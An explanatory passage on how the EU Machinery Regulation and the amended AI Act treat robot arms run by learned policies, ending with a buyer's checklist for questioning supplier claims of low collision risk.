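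In the EU, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that meets all of these conditions:

- it serves a safety function
- its maker sells it separately
- its failure endangers people
- the machine can work without it, or with a normal component in its place

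The policy at the post is not a safety component, because its job is to move the parts. A separately sold camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm would be a safety component, but not if it protected only the finish of the parts.

Some safety components must be assessed by a third party. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, lists six categories that need this assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation's list of definitions has no entry for self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether a network that stopped learning before delivery belongs in the category. A manufacturer who plans to use such a network in a stop function should settle this with the assessment body early.

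This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that machinery has moved to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap and gives August 2028 as the Commission's deadline for writing AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

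Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change such as retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. A retrained policy that stays within the same certified stop and speed limit may not meet this definition. Either way, the old trial record loses most of its value as evidence about the retrained policy.

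### A checklist for claims of low collision risk

Suppose a supplier advertises an arm with "no collisions in 5,000 episodes and a PL d stop". The test record supports, at best, an upper bound of 6 collisions in 10,000 episodes, and the performance level covers only faults in the stop itself. A buyer can ask the supplier the following questions.

| Question | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which contacts count? | The count leaves out light touches, the elbow or the carried part |
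| What is the unit? | The claim gives a rate per hour without the pace of work, or offers PFHd as a collision rate |
| Where did the scenes come from? | The testers chose them, or left out awkward ones |
| How many independent episodes and collisions were there? | The supplier gives only a percentage, or counts repeats of one scene as new scenes |
| What is the upper bound, and at what confidence? | The testers restarted the count after a collision, or report the best of several versions |
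| Which version did they test? | The policy, gripper, cameras or speed limit have changed since |
| How much of the claim rests on simulation or near misses? | Nobody compared the simulator with the real arm, or the result depends on the assumed tail |
| How much rests on prior confidence? | Without the prior, the bound rises above the limit |
| How did the testers stage demands on the stop? | They used one speed, good light and well-placed parts |
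| What do the policy and the stop have in common? | Both rely on the same camera or the same map |
| What can the stop not protect? | Fragile objects, unlisted obstacles and intended contact are part of the job |
| Who records collisions in use, and what happens after one? | Nobody does, or the arm simply restarts |
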